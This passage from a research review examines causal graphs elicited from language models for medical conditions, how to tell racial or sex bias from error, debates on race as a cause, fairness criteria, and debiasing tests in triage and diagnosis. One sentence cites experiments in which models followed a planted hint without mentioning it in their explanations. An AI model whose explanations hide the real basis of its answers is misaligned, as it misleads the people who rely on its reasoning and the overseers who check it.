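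Komarasamy and colleagues therefore used the data differently. Their method, CLARA, has the model draw a batch of graphs, scores each against the patient data, puts the best seven into the next prompt as examples, and repeats this five times. It then merges the seven best graphs. The merged graph had an intervention distance of zero, but this doesn't mean it matched the experts' graph. It contained all 31 of the experts' arrows and 30 more. A graph of thirteen variables can have at most 78 arrows without a loop, and one with all 78 would also have scored zero if it put the variables in the right order.

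An obstetrician rated 26 of the 30 extra arrows as established and the other four as plausible. If these ratings are right, the original expert graph lacked nearly half of the established arrows, and many "spurious" edges in the 2025 study may have been correct. However, the obstetrician was rating arrows that the program had proposed, each shown with a statistic on how strongly the data supported it. Mixing in some deliberately false arrows would have made the test harder.

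### Comparing three invented patients

When asked a direct question, a model may repeat a sentence it has read or give the answer its post-training favours. For example, ChatGPT rated Black and white children as equally at risk of obesity when researchers asked it directly. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues, 2026) instead infers a model's assumptions from choices it makes about patients. The study tested two open models from OpenAI on multiple sclerosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which damages the lungs.

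Each prompt describes three patients. One example uses two lung tests, which measure how much air a person can force out in a second (airflow) and how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood (gas transfer). All values are in standard deviations from the average.

| | Airflow | Gas transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | −0.5 | missing |
| Patient 2 | +0.5 | missing |
| Patient 3 | 0 | +1 |

The researchers prompt the model to infer the missing values and then choose whether Patient 1 or Patient 2 is more similar to Patient 3. On airflow alone, the two are equally similar to Patient 3. A model that assumes the two test results rise and fall together will choose Patient 2, whose gas transfer would then probably be above average too. The researchers vary both of Patient 3's values over a grid, repeat the question at least three times at each point, and measure how much extra gas transfer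 outweighs a given shortfall in airflow.

They fit the choices with logistic regression:

Pr(Patient 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x + b₂y))

Here x is Patient 3's airflow and y is Patient 3's gas transfer. The ratio b₂/b₁ is the amount of airflow that influences the choice as much as one unit of gas transfer. If the ratio is 0.5, gas transfer one standard deviation above average influences the choice as much as airflow half a standard deviation above average.

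To turn this ratio into a correlation, Kabus and colleagues assume that the model treats Patient 3's airflow reading as an imperfect measurement. The model then improves on it with a second estimate, based on gas transfer, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Under these assumptions,

b₂/b₁ = (w₂/w₁) × (s₁/s₂) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation the model assumes, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two tests, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the direct reading and the second estimate. The researchers then swap the roles of the two tests and multiply the two ratios. The standard deviations cancel, and they take the square root of the product as the correlation.

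But the weights don't cancel. In the paper's own model,

w₂/w₁ = σ² / (σ² + s₁²(1 − ρ²))

where σ² is the variance of the measurement error. This is below 1 unless the correlation is perfect, and swapping the tests only multiplies it by another number below 1. Suppose both tests and their errors have a variance of 1 and the true correlation is 0.5. The weight ratio is 1/1.75 = 0.57, and the method returns 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.29. With an error variance of 0.25, it returns 0.125. The paper treats the product of the two ratios as approximately ρ² and makes no correction for this. Its conclusion warns only in general terms that the estimates depend on the assumptions behind them.

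The method may work better than its own theory implies. With a correlation of ρ, a model that follows the prompt exactly fills in gas transfer as −0.5ρ for Patient 1 and +0.5ρ for Patient 2, then picks the nearer patient. Patient 3 is nearer to Patient 2 whenever x + ρy is above zero, so the ratio b₂/b₁ is exactly ρ. This explanation and the method's own theory predict the same kind of straight boundary between the two choices, so the good fit that the researchers report doesn't show which is correct. The sign of an estimated correlation is therefore easier to trust than its size.

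The sizes of the correlations are also doubtful because some of them contradict each other. For COPD, the method gives a correlation of 0.69 between airflow and a second airflow measure, the share of a full breath that a person can force out in one second. It gives 0.55 between airflow and total lung capacity, and −0.55 between the second measure and lung capacity. No population could have all three correlations, because the first two mean that the third can't be lower than about −0.22. If the method shrinks correlations, the true mismatch is even larger. The model estimates each pair of tests separately, so its answers may not fit one consistent picture of these patients. The prompt also reminds the model that clinical variables "tend to be highly correlated", which could push every estimate upwards.

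Many of the estimates make medical sense. The airflow measures correlate strongly with one another, as they should, and most correlations for multiple sclerosis are weaker. The estimates are also steadier than direct answers. When the researchers asked 50 times for a correlation coefficient, the answers typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. For fine-particle air pollution and lung capacity, some answers clustered around a positive figure and others around a negative one. But steady estimates can still be wrong, and the study did not compare its estimates with measurements from real patients.

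### From correlations to arrows

A correlation has no direction, so Kabus and colleagues added a step called invariant causal prediction. If smoking damages gas transfer, the relationship between them should stay the same in different populations, even if one population smokes far more. A correlation with another source may change. For each disease, they described three populations to the model and collected a separate set of correlations for each population. For COPD, the populations were long-term smokers at a city clinic, non-smokers in a polluted city, and people with obesity in a rural area with clean air.

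From these they calculated the slope that relates each possible set of causes to an outcome in each population, and tested whether the slopes were equal. The test statistic adds up the squared differences between each population's slopes and their shared average, giving more weight to the more precise estimates:

W = Σ (βₑ − β̄)ᵀ Λₑ (βₑ − β̄)

Here βₑ holds the slopes in population e, β̄ is the weighted average of these slopes across populations, and Λₑ is the precision of the estimates. A large W means the relationship differs between populations. The researchers rejected a set of causes if its p-value was below 0.05, and drew an arrow only from variables that appeared in every remaining set.

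Five arrows remained, three for COPD and two for multiple sclerosis. The COPD arrows ran from smoking to gas transfer, from air pollution to total lung capacity, and from body mass index to a measure of airway resistance. The multiple sclerosis arrows ran from one type of brain lesion to overall disability and from a blood protein to hand function. The smoking arrow passed easily, with a p-value of 0.72. The arrows from pollution and body mass index depended on p-values between 0.052 and 0.061, so a slightly stricter test would have removed both.

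The method found no cause for the second airflow measure, although smoking clearly affects it. Kabus and colleagues attribute this to caution, but every possible set of causes failed the test. The model's answers about smoking and airflow changed with the population described, which may reflect how the model responds to descriptions more than any fact about lungs.

Invariant causal prediction normally uses data from real populations, which can contradict a researcher's beliefs. Here, all the evidence comes from one model's answers about imaginary patients. If the model's training text repeats the same false claim about smokers, city dwellers and people with obesity, the claim will appear invariant. The design also fixed which variables could be causes, so the method could not have revealed a reversed arrow. Kabus and colleagues did not include race or sex as variables. Testing them indirectly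 would be valuable because it might avoid the caution that post-training adds to direct answers.

### Larger tests

Several 2026 studies asked models for arrows on a larger scale. They usually report precision, the share of a model's arrows that are in the reference graph, and recall, the share of the reference graph's arrows that the model found. F1, a common summary of the two, is high only if both are high.

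In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on six published graphs, using five styles of prompt and about 2.5 million questions. The table shows the averages for the five larger models on the four medical graphs.

| Graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lung disease (a small textbook example) | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| COVID-19 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
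| Liver disease | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Nerve and muscle disease | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The models found about half of the true arrows or more, but on the larger graphs they drew far more false arrows than true ones. True arrows are rare in a large graph. The graph for nerve and muscle disease has 186 variables and 34,410 possible arrows, so a model that wrongly draws a quarter of the absent arrows adds more than 8,000 false ones. Giving the models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step often led them to draw more arrows without making the arrows much more accurate.

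Kumar and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. The models wrongly affirmed a direct arrow for 40% of pairs in which one variable affects the other only through a mediator, and for 36% of pairs in which the arrow runs the other way. The rate was 28% for all other absent arrows. The models could therefore partly tell related variables from unrelated ones, but they were bad at telling direct causes from indirect ones and causes from effects. They made more than four fifths of their mistakes about indirect and reversed arrows with a stated confidence of at least 80%. Agreement between prompts or models seemed to predict correct answers better than stated confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

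*InsightFlow* (2026) found a similar excess of links when it used a language model to draw a graph of each patient's problems from 46 therapy sessions. The model's graphs resembled those of two human annotators about as much as the annotators' graphs resembled each other. But they averaged 1.06 triangles, in which three variables are all linked to one another, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the annotators' graphs. A triangle often means that someone has drawn a chain of causes and then added a direct link from the first variable to the last.

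That test concerned causes in a text given to the model, rather than causal links it had already learned. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on this kind of reading. The best model scored an average of 49.57% at detecting whether a passage stated a causal link as a fact, while human annotators found 95% of such links. Statements like "scientists believe X causes Y" did not count. A model that can't separate a reported belief from a stated fact in a passage may well have confused the two in training.

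Most of these models are small by current standards, and GPT-5.2's results on pregnancy suggest that stronger ones miss fewer arrows. However, high scores on famous graphs mean little, because models may have memorised those graphs. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* reports that GPT-4, given only the name of a well-known graph for patient monitoring, listed all its variables, but couldn't do the same for a graph of Alzheimer's disease that specialists had published more recently. A model reached an F1 of 0.93 on a lung-disease graph from the 1980s and 1990s literature, but only about 0.55 on the Alzheimer's graph, which is of similar size.

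The questioning method also made a large difference on the Alzheimer's graph. Asking about each pair of variables gave an F1 of 0.22. The higher figure came from a breadth-first search, which *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) also describes. The model first names the variables that nothing else on the list causes, then names the direct effects of each variable in turn. For the 13 pregnancy variables, this would take about 14 questions instead of 156. However, the search fixes each answer before moving on, so an early mistake affects later steps.

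### Whether a model should decide

Researchers who want to discover true causes disagree about how much a language model should influence the graph. Wu and colleagues would restrict models to "non-decisional support" and object even to using a model's arrows as a starting assumption that can be revised in light of data. Methods that do this typically add two scores, one for how well a graph fits the data and one for how well it matches the model's arrows. Only the first grows with the number of patients, so the balance between them can be arbitrary. When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 14 small data sets, most of the false arrows produced by poor prompts remained after the comparison with data. They also warn that some published successes come from prompts that already contain the answer.

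In practice, it is hard to use a language model to support a search without also letting it decide part of the outcome. In Wu and colleagues' method, a score based on data determines the final choice, but the model first removes pairs of variables that it rates as very unlikely to be causally related. If the search never returns to those pairs, the model's rating alone rules out an arrow between them.

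The opposing argument is that when two variables are correlated and nothing else is known, an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well, so the direction has to come from another source. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential* reports that combining a model's arrows with a standard data-based program worked better than either alone. On the Alzheimer's graph, the combination's F1 was 0.66 or 0.73, depending on the statistical test. The program could not delete an arrow that the model had proposed, which is what Wu and colleagues oppose. Using the data to prune the combined graph made it less accurate. Similarly, in the pregnancy studies, patient data made most of the models' whole graphs worse.

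All of these results measure agreement with graphs drawn by specialists, who read the same journals that models are trained on and may make the same errors. Patient data is a more independent check, though it can't answer every question.

A practical compromise is to have a model draft the graph and people check it. In *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), a study of hospital care, GPT-5-mini drew a separate graph for each patient, with an average of 14 variables and 21 arrows. It had to support its output with quotes from the patient's chart, and reviewers could see the graph, the reasoning and the chart side by side.

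Someone looking for bias instead wants to record what a model claims, including false claims, so correcting the graph first would defeat the purpose. When Mathur and colleagues used patient data to correct the whole graphs for children on life support, they removed about 60% of the spurious arrows, the ones an auditor would most want to see.

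## How to tell bias from error and from real differences in such a graph

In the pregnancy study by Mathur and colleagues, Gemini drew an arrow from race to high blood pressure at the start of pregnancy. The arrow remained after correction with patient data, but the specialists' graph did not contain it. It looks like a racial bias that Gemini learned from text, but Gemini could have drawn it by chance, or because it draws too many arrows of every kind. The arrow could also be right, since high blood pressure is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans. Four checks help separate these explanations.

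### Four checks on one arrow

Repeating and rewording the question shows whether a model makes a claim consistently. Mathur and colleagues ran each prompt five times, but under the rule they describe for combining the answers, an arrow that appeared in only one run would enter the graph unless it closed a loop. An arrow that Gemini had a 20% chance of drawing in each run would have a 67% chance of appearing at least once in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵). The researchers don't report how many runs contained the race arrow, but they have published the models' responses, so others could count. Rewording matters too, because GPT-3's graphs changed when Long and colleagues put "according to medical doctors" in front of a sentence.

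If the claim is consistent, a reference graph can show whether it is wrong. The graph helps little here, because Mathur and colleagues say that their experts drew only the causes they knew of. The experts were willing to treat race as a cause, since they drew an arrow from race to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The graph also can't reveal a mistake that the experts and the model both picked up from the same journals. Randomised trials are a more independent check on claims such as whether a change of diet lowers blood pressure, but they can't test race in the same way, because researchers can't assign people a race.

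Patient data are also independent of the experts, and the fact that the arrow remained in the graph suggests that race and high blood pressure were correlated among these women. But the evidence is thin, because only about 104 of the 3,856 women (2.7%) had high blood pressure at the start of pregnancy. Black women made up 11.2% of the whole group, so about 12 of them would have had the condition if their rate matched the average.

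A wrong arrow is evidence of skew only if the model's errors go in the same direction across many diseases or groups. Besides race, Gemini's corrected graph gave high blood pressure three causes that the experts had left out. It also added polycystic ovary syndrome as a cause of pre-eclampsia, and physical activity as a cause of high blood pressure that begins during pregnancy. Race accounts for one of the six extra arrows into these three conditions, so the error looks more like a general excess of arrows than a problem with race.

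False arrows from race to disease suggest a skew about race only if the model draws them at well above its usual error rate. Suppose a model draws a false arrow from race to 12 of 40 diseases, or 30%. The models that Kumar and colleagues tested wrongly affirmed a similar share of absent arrows, 28%, even after the researchers had set aside indirect and reversed ones. An arrow from "race" also doesn't specify which group has the higher risk, so an auditor has to ask about each group separately to find out whether the errors always assign the higher risk to the same one.

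A consistent, one-sided error could still come from raters' preferences or the prompt. To trace it to the training text, researchers can count causal statements in the model's own corpus and test whether the counts predict the model's errors. Testing whether they predict its answers is not enough, because people often write true claims and an accurate model affirms them, so the counts would predict even an unbiased model's answers.

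Google has not published Gemini's training text, so outsiders can't run this last check on the race arrow. The nearest evidence comes from *Seeds of Stereotypes*, in which GPT-4 exaggerated the share of Black patients with high blood pressure far more than online text did. That gap suggests that word counts explain only part of the exaggeration, but the study tested a different model and used online text as a substitute for its training text.

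### Which studies meet the checks

The table applies the four checks to six of the studies closest to the question.

| Study | Repeats or rewording | Reference | Lean across groups | Counts in a corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Several wordings | Four small graphs | Not tested | None |
| Mathur and colleagues | Five runs, two formats | Two expert graphs | Not tested | None, only totals from Google Scholar |
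| Kumar and colleagues | Five prompt styles | Six published graphs | Not tested | None |
| Feng and colleagues | Ten runs | Two databases of relations | Not tested | The models' own corpora |
| Chen and colleagues (*Cross-Care*) | Ten templates | US prevalence for 15 diseases | Tested | The Pile, which matched poorly on ethnicity |
| *Seeds of Stereotypes* | 1,000 invented patients per disease, from an earlier study | US share of cases | Tested | A substitute corpus, with a partial match |

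None of the six meets all four checks for causal claims. *Cross-Care* comes closest, but it measured which groups a model associates with a disease and did not test claims about causes. Feng and colleagues linked causal claims to the models' own training text and supported the link by experiment, but most of the relations they studied did not involve patient groups.

A study could combine the two designs with an open model such as Olmo 3. Researchers would ask the model about arrows from each ethnic group to several dozen diseases, in many wordings, and compare its answers with a reference. They would then search its training corpus for sentences that state each false arrow. If the false arrows the model affirmed were the ones stated more often in the corpus, and a copy trained without those sentences affirmed them less, that would be strong evidence that they came from the text.

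### What a direct arrow leaves out

The list of variables for the pregnancy study included race, but not income, discrimination, diet or access to care. Suppose that race affects income, income affects diet, and diet affects blood pressure. Without income and diet on the list, a correct graph would show that chain as a single "direct" arrow from race to high blood pressure. Such an arrow can therefore appear because variables are missing, even when the model has made no error.

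Some of Gemini's other extra arrows are harder to justify than the race arrow, for which the likely intermediate steps were not on the list. Mathur and colleagues point out that Gemini drew arrows from polycystic ovary syndrome but none to body mass index, an intermediate step that its graph could have shown.

Evidence for such paths comes mostly from studies of non-pregnant adults. MDedge, a medical news service, summarises a 2018 study by Howard, Cushman and colleagues on why Black adults develop high blood pressure more often than white adults. The "Southern" diet, high in fried food, processed meat and sweet drinks, accounted for 51.6% of the excess risk among Black men and 29.2% among Black women. Among men, a high ratio of sodium to potassium in the diet and having no education beyond high school each accounted for 12.3%. These shares can't be added together, because salty food is part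 of the Southern diet. The role of particular foods is also less certain than these percentages make it seem. Chan, Stamler and Elliott (2015), in *Dietary Factors and Higher Blood Pressure in African-Americans*, found consistent differences in diet but concluded that the influence of specific dietary factors remained unclear.

Other paths affect whether treatment works. HealthDay's *Social Determinants of Health Explain Disparities in Treatment-Resistant Hypertension* (2024) describes a study that followed 5,031 adults on blood pressure drugs for a median of 9.5 years. High blood pressure that appeared to resist treatment developed in 24.0% of the Black adults and 15.9% of the white adults, and social conditions explained part of the gap. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Adverse Economic and Social Conditions Increase Risk of Hypertension* lists a household income below $35,000, a lack of health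 insurance and a disadvantaged neighbourhood among these conditions. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *Interventions with social determinants of health may help prevent uncontrolled blood pressure* adds a local shortage of health professionals. None of these conditions is a direct measure of discrimination, although discrimination can affect all of them.

Each reading of the arrow suggests a different response:

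| Reading of the arrow | What could lower blood pressure |
|---|---|
| Race → blood pressure, through biology | Drugs chosen by race, if they work differently |
| Race → diet → blood pressure | Less salt and better food, for patients of any race who need it |
| Race → income → blood pressure | Cheaper food and medicine, or more money |
| Race → access to care → blood pressure | Insurance, nearby clinics and earlier appointments |
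| Race → discrimination → blood pressure | Changes in how employers, landlords and clinics treat people |

A doctor who accepts the biological reading learns nothing from it about the patient's diet or whether she can afford her tablets. That reading could also distort the choice of drug. The American Heart Association reports that the 2025 US guideline recommends four classes of drug for initial treatment, and a model that mistook race for biology might rule some of them out for Black patients. Race would be the wrong test for a pregnant woman, because two of the four classes, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin II receptor blockers, can harm a fetus whatever the mother's race.

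Researchers often estimate how much of a gap passes through a mediator, such as income, by fitting one statistical model without the mediator and one with it. In the simplest version, described by VanderWeele (2016), the effect that remains in the second model is the direct effect, and the drop from the first model to the second is the indirect effect. Suppose that 6% of Black women and 3% of white women have high blood pressure, and that the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1 when researchers compare women with the same diet and income. Diet and income then account for 2 of the 3 points, provided that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediators and blood pressure. The remaining point need not be biological, since it could come from discrimination, access to care, or a crude measure of income that groups $36,000 and $70,000 together.

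The result also depends on where income belongs in the graph. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that family income at birth may be a confounder, because history linked it to race before the person was born. Income in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator. If so, a researcher who adjusts for adult income and calls the remainder "the effect of race" leaves out the part of the effect that acts through income.

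The simplest way to test what the direct arrow in Gemini's graph meant would be to add income, discrimination, diet and access to care to the list of variables and prompt Gemini again. If longer paths replaced the direct arrow, it had summarised those paths in the first graph. If the arrow remained, it would represent a further effect, and an auditor could ask for the mechanism. Mathur and colleagues did not run this test. Until someone does, the short list of variables explains the arrow at least as well as biased text does.

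### Whether race and sex can be causes

Some researchers would reject the arrow whatever the data showed. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that something can be a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. On this view, race and sex are attributes of a person, and a difference between groups is only an association. In *Is race a cause?*, Marcellesi (2013) reconstructs the reasoning. An effect is the difference between what happens to a person and what would have happened to the same person had the cause been different. If a person could not have been of another race and still been the same person, there is no second outcome to compare, and the effect of race is undefined.

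In 2014 the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed a way around the problem. Researchers can ask how much of the gap in blood pressure would remain if Black people had the same distribution of income and education as white people, instead of imagining that a Black woman is white. This is an intervention on income and education, which most people accept as causes. The philosophers Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour replied in a commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*, that race can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. Mathur and colleagues cite them when explaining how to read an arrow from a variable that nobody could sensibly change, such as family history. Such an arrow describes how a condition came about, without implying that anyone could intervene.

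The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who devised the "do" notation, defends a similar position in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018). He argues that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, as height and hormone levels respond to sex. Critics of such claims point out that losing weight by dieting may affect health differently from losing it by exercising, so "the effect of obesity" is ambiguous. Pearl answers that this standard would also rule out blood pressure as a cause, because its effects depend on how one changes it, yet doctors measure blood pressure because they think it affects the body.

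Marcellesi argues from a hypothetical case of discrimination, in which an employer pays workers from group A 30% less than equally qualified workers from group B. The natural explanation is that a worker in group A earns less because of her race, and would have earned more had she belonged to group B. Holland's side can reply that the cause is the employer's perception of her race. Marcellesi then asks what caused that perception. If it was only her skin colour, the employer is strictly discriminating by colour, and the explanation leaves out race.

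A more cautious view is that nobody can yet tell. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, gives two reasons to withhold judgement. Segregation can leave too few Black and white people in the same circumstances to compare. Race may also combine several causes, as total cholesterol does. One type of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it, so a change in the total has no single effect. The first reason is especially strong for a data set with perhaps a dozen or a few dozen Black women who have the condition.

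*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* suggests that much of this may be a "storm in a teacup" for epidemiologists. The commentary accepts the plain claim that race or sex causes a disease, but asks for care with numerical claims, such as that a group would have had a 20% lower risk if its members had been of another race. Holland's rule can't explain why Gemini's arrow was wrong and the experts' arrows were right. Nobody can assign people an age or a race, so the rule would also remove the experts' arrows from age to high blood pressure and from race to pre-eclampsia. The rule is useful in practice because it directs attention to income, diet and care, which someone could change.

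The dispute matters less for tests of a language model, because a researcher can easily change the race or sex stated in a prompt. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* gives a similar example, in which doctors judge fictitious patients whose race the researchers assign at random. Such experiments manipulate a signal of race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* makes this point about names on job applications, which affect employers only because they carry information about race. A model may also associate the word "Black" in a prompt with a low income, so a change in its advice doesn't show whether race or presumed income was responsible. Sex raises a similar problem, because manipulating "being female" could mean several quite different things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability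 Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* notes.

### Fair and unfair paths

Causal graphs can also help to define fair advice. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) proposes that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

Pr(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the model's prediction or advice, A is the group, and X is everything else known about the patient. The left side describes the patient as she is, in group a, and the right side describes her as she would have been in group a′, including any resulting changes to her income, diet and health.

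A weaker rule would only require the average advice to be the same whether everyone were in one group or everyone were in the other. A model could satisfy it while recommending too much treatment for half of a group and too little for the rest, which is the paper's reason for preferring the stricter rule. But the stricter rule's result depends on a causal graph and on counterfactual assumptions that often can't be checked against data.

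The stricter rule can do harm if applied literally in medicine. Suppose a model recommends treatment when the upper blood pressure reading is at least 140. A pregnant Black woman has a reading of 145, but it would have been 135 if she had been white and had the diet and care that would probably have come with that. The model would not have recommended treatment at 135, so its recommendation counts as unfair under the rule, even though she needs the treatment. The model would pass a test that uses a counterfactual pair of prompts, because both prompts would give her reading as 145 and differ only in the word for her race.

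Path-specific fairness deals with this by changing the patient's group only along the paths that someone judges unfair. In this example, race may affect the advice through her actual blood pressure, but not through an assumption that Black women exaggerate their symptoms. Other paths are harder to classify, such as the one through her medical records, where poor access to care may have left gaps.

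No calculation can decide which paths are fair. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports the philosopher Lily Hu's view that causal theories of race involve "ineliminable substantive moral and political considerations". Some critics go further and reject the separation into paths. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) discusses the view that a group's place in a social hierarchy is part of what race is. If so, holding income, housing and schooling fixed removes much of race itself. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) criticises the search for a "direct effect" of race on similar grounds. The objection is a good reason not to call the direct effect "the effect of race", but a doctor still needs to know whether diet or access to care is the problem.

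### What a correct graph can hide

A biased model can produce a graph with every arrow in the right place, because ordinary arrows don't show the size of an effect. *Seeds of Stereotypes* contrasts the accurate claim that women are much more likely to have lupus with the false claim that only women have it. Both claims give the same arrow from sex to lupus. Likewise, an arrow from race to sarcoidosis doesn't show whether a model has the true ratio of risks or GPT-4's hugely inflated one. An auditor therefore also has to ask for numbers or estimate them from many generated cases.

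A model may also answer questions about a causal graph correctly but ignore the graph when it advises patients. The chatbots in the childhood obesity study showed a similar gap between their views on poverty and their everyday answers. A model could draw the path from race through access to care to high blood pressure, then tell a woman who has no doctor to eat less salt. Neither Mathur and colleagues nor *Seeds of Stereotypes* compared a model's causal graph with its advice. To do so, researchers would have to ask the same model for a graph and for advice in separate conversations, so that the graph could not influence the advice, and check whether the model told patients to act on the causes it had named.

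## What reduces the bias and what does not

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing a model's training text, its later training, its prompt, its internal numbers or its finished answers. Most tests of these methods check whether a model's answers stay the same when the patient's sex or race changes. Fewer check whether the answers become more accurate, and a method can make answers more consistent across patients without making them more accurate.

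### Changing the training text

Feng and colleagues' experiment is still the best evidence that different text can change a model's claims, but it used invented claims and did not rebalance a real corpus.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* argues that rebalancing the training text is unlikely to be enough. It found that 65.6% of ClinicalBERT's significant outputs contradicted the word frequencies in the hospital notes, and concluded that most of the bias came from the model. But the study did not retrain the model on rebalanced notes. Bias that contradicts the word counts can still come from text, because ClinicalBERT was trained on general text before the notes and because word counts miss much of what a passage means. The finding is still evidence against the simplest plan, which is to mention every group equally often.

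Further training on medical text does not fix the bias either. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, compared general models with models trained on medical or scientific writing. The models decided whether to give pain medication to patients in 50 short cases, while the researchers varied the patients' race and sex. Two medical models treated Hispanic women differently: Palmyra-Med favoured them for one of five types of pain, and Meditron gave them medication less often for three. The researchers compared eight groups two at a time, making 28 comparisons for each model and type of pain, so some differences would appear by chance. The results are weak evidence that medical training adds bias, but they give no sign that it removes any. Medical pretraining also barely changed the rankings in *Cross-Care*. *Beyond Accuracy*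 warns that a medical model's accuracy can make its explanations look more trustworthy than they are.

### Fine-tuning on balanced cases

In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) used difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, each with four possible answers. They varied the patient's gender and ethnicity in each case, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 1,409 examples balanced across the groups. The table shows how many percentage points the model's accuracy changed when a case named the patient's gender or ethnicity instead of leaving it out.

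| Patient described as | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Male | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

Benkirane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduced gender bias but made ethnic bias worse. The gap between men and women shrank from 1.6 points to 1.0, while the gap between the ethnic groups with the best and worst results grew from 6.0 to 7.9. Even the improvement on gender is doubtful, because stating a patient's gender slightly raised accuracy before fine-tuning but lowered it by 2.5 to 3.5 points afterwards.

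They also report that correct answers can rest on biased reasoning. To measure this, they scored the language of explanations on a scale from masculine (negative) to feminine (positive). GPT-3.5 was equally accurate on Arab patients with two different prompts, but one prompt produced explanations with more feminine language. Fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4o mini to write explanations cut the average score for female patients from 3.02 to 0.13, but it made the language in cardiology more masculine, moving the score from −1.24 to −1.94.

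The scale is a poor measure of medical reasoning, though. "She is sick" scores 0.22 and "he is sick" scores −0.14, so the score depends partly on the pronoun. No doctors reviewed the explanations. The study therefore shows that accuracy scores can miss changes in wording, but not that the medical arguments were wrong. The experiments in which models followed a planted hint without mentioning it in their explanations are stronger evidence that a plausible explanation can leave out the real reason for an answer.

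Training on feedback could target bias more directly. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025), a review, proposes a reward that penalises a model when its diagnostic accuracy differs between groups, but this proposal has no measured result. A model could avoid a penalty on the gap alone by becoming less accurate for the group it diagnosed best, so the reward would also have to increase with accuracy.

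### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

The cheapest remedy is to tell a model to ignore demographic details. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested this on 9,346 emergency department records from a Boston hospital. They wrote each record up twice, changing only the patient's sex and an invented first name. Five models then rated urgency on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5, using four prompts:

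- a plain request
- the same request with an instruction to ignore demographics
- a request to reason step by step
- the plain request with name, age and sex removed.

The first figure in each cell is the share of pairs in which the two ratings differed. The second, calculated from the paper's ratios, is the net gap in percentage points. It is positive if the model more often rated the woman as less urgent, and negative if it more often rated the man as less urgent.

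| Model | Plain | Told to ignore demographics | Step by step | Details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% / +4.4 | 11.3% / +4.1 | 57.5% / +8.6 | 11.9% / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% / +1.7 | 11.7% / +0.6 | 11.6% / 0.0 | 0.5% / 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% / +0.5 | 38.1% / −4.2 | 46.9% / −3.5 | 4.8% / 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% / −0.5 | 34.3% / +0.8 | 46.9% / +0.9 | 13.5% / −0.5 |
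| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% / −1.8 | 48.9% / −1.0 | 63.9% / −3.4 | 63.5% / −0.3 |

Without name, age and sex, the two versions of a patient should be the same prompt, so the last column shows how often each model answers the same question differently. Nemotron did so in 63.5% of pairs, even at temperature 0. Much of the disagreement under the plain prompt may therefore be noise, at least for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. Young and Matthews interpret this disagreement as sensitivity to gender in all five models, but they measured noise separately only for Gemini. The net gap is better evidence of bias because random changes should go in both directions about equally often.

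Telling the models to ignore demographics cut Gemini's gap by about two thirds and hardly changed DeepSeek's. It created a 4.2-point gap against men in GPT-4.1 Nano. Asking for step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek's gap and reduced all five models' agreement with the hospital's ratings. Gemini's gap disappeared under that prompt, but only because the model put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. A change that large could also come from the researchers' software misreading the longer answers.

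Other studies of step-by-step prompts are more favourable. Poulain and colleagues found that such prompts reduced differences between groups on average, although GPT-4 got worse on chronic cancer pain. Their prompts included worked examples with explanations, which may help more than only asking the model to reason. With these prompts, one model, Gemma, refused medication in fewer than 0.2% of cases, so any gap between groups would have been too small to matter much in practice. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) tested models that take speech as input and found that step-by-step prompts reduced the average age gap in recommendations for surgery from 4.9 to 3.7 points. But the number of models with a significant gap rose from four to five out of six.

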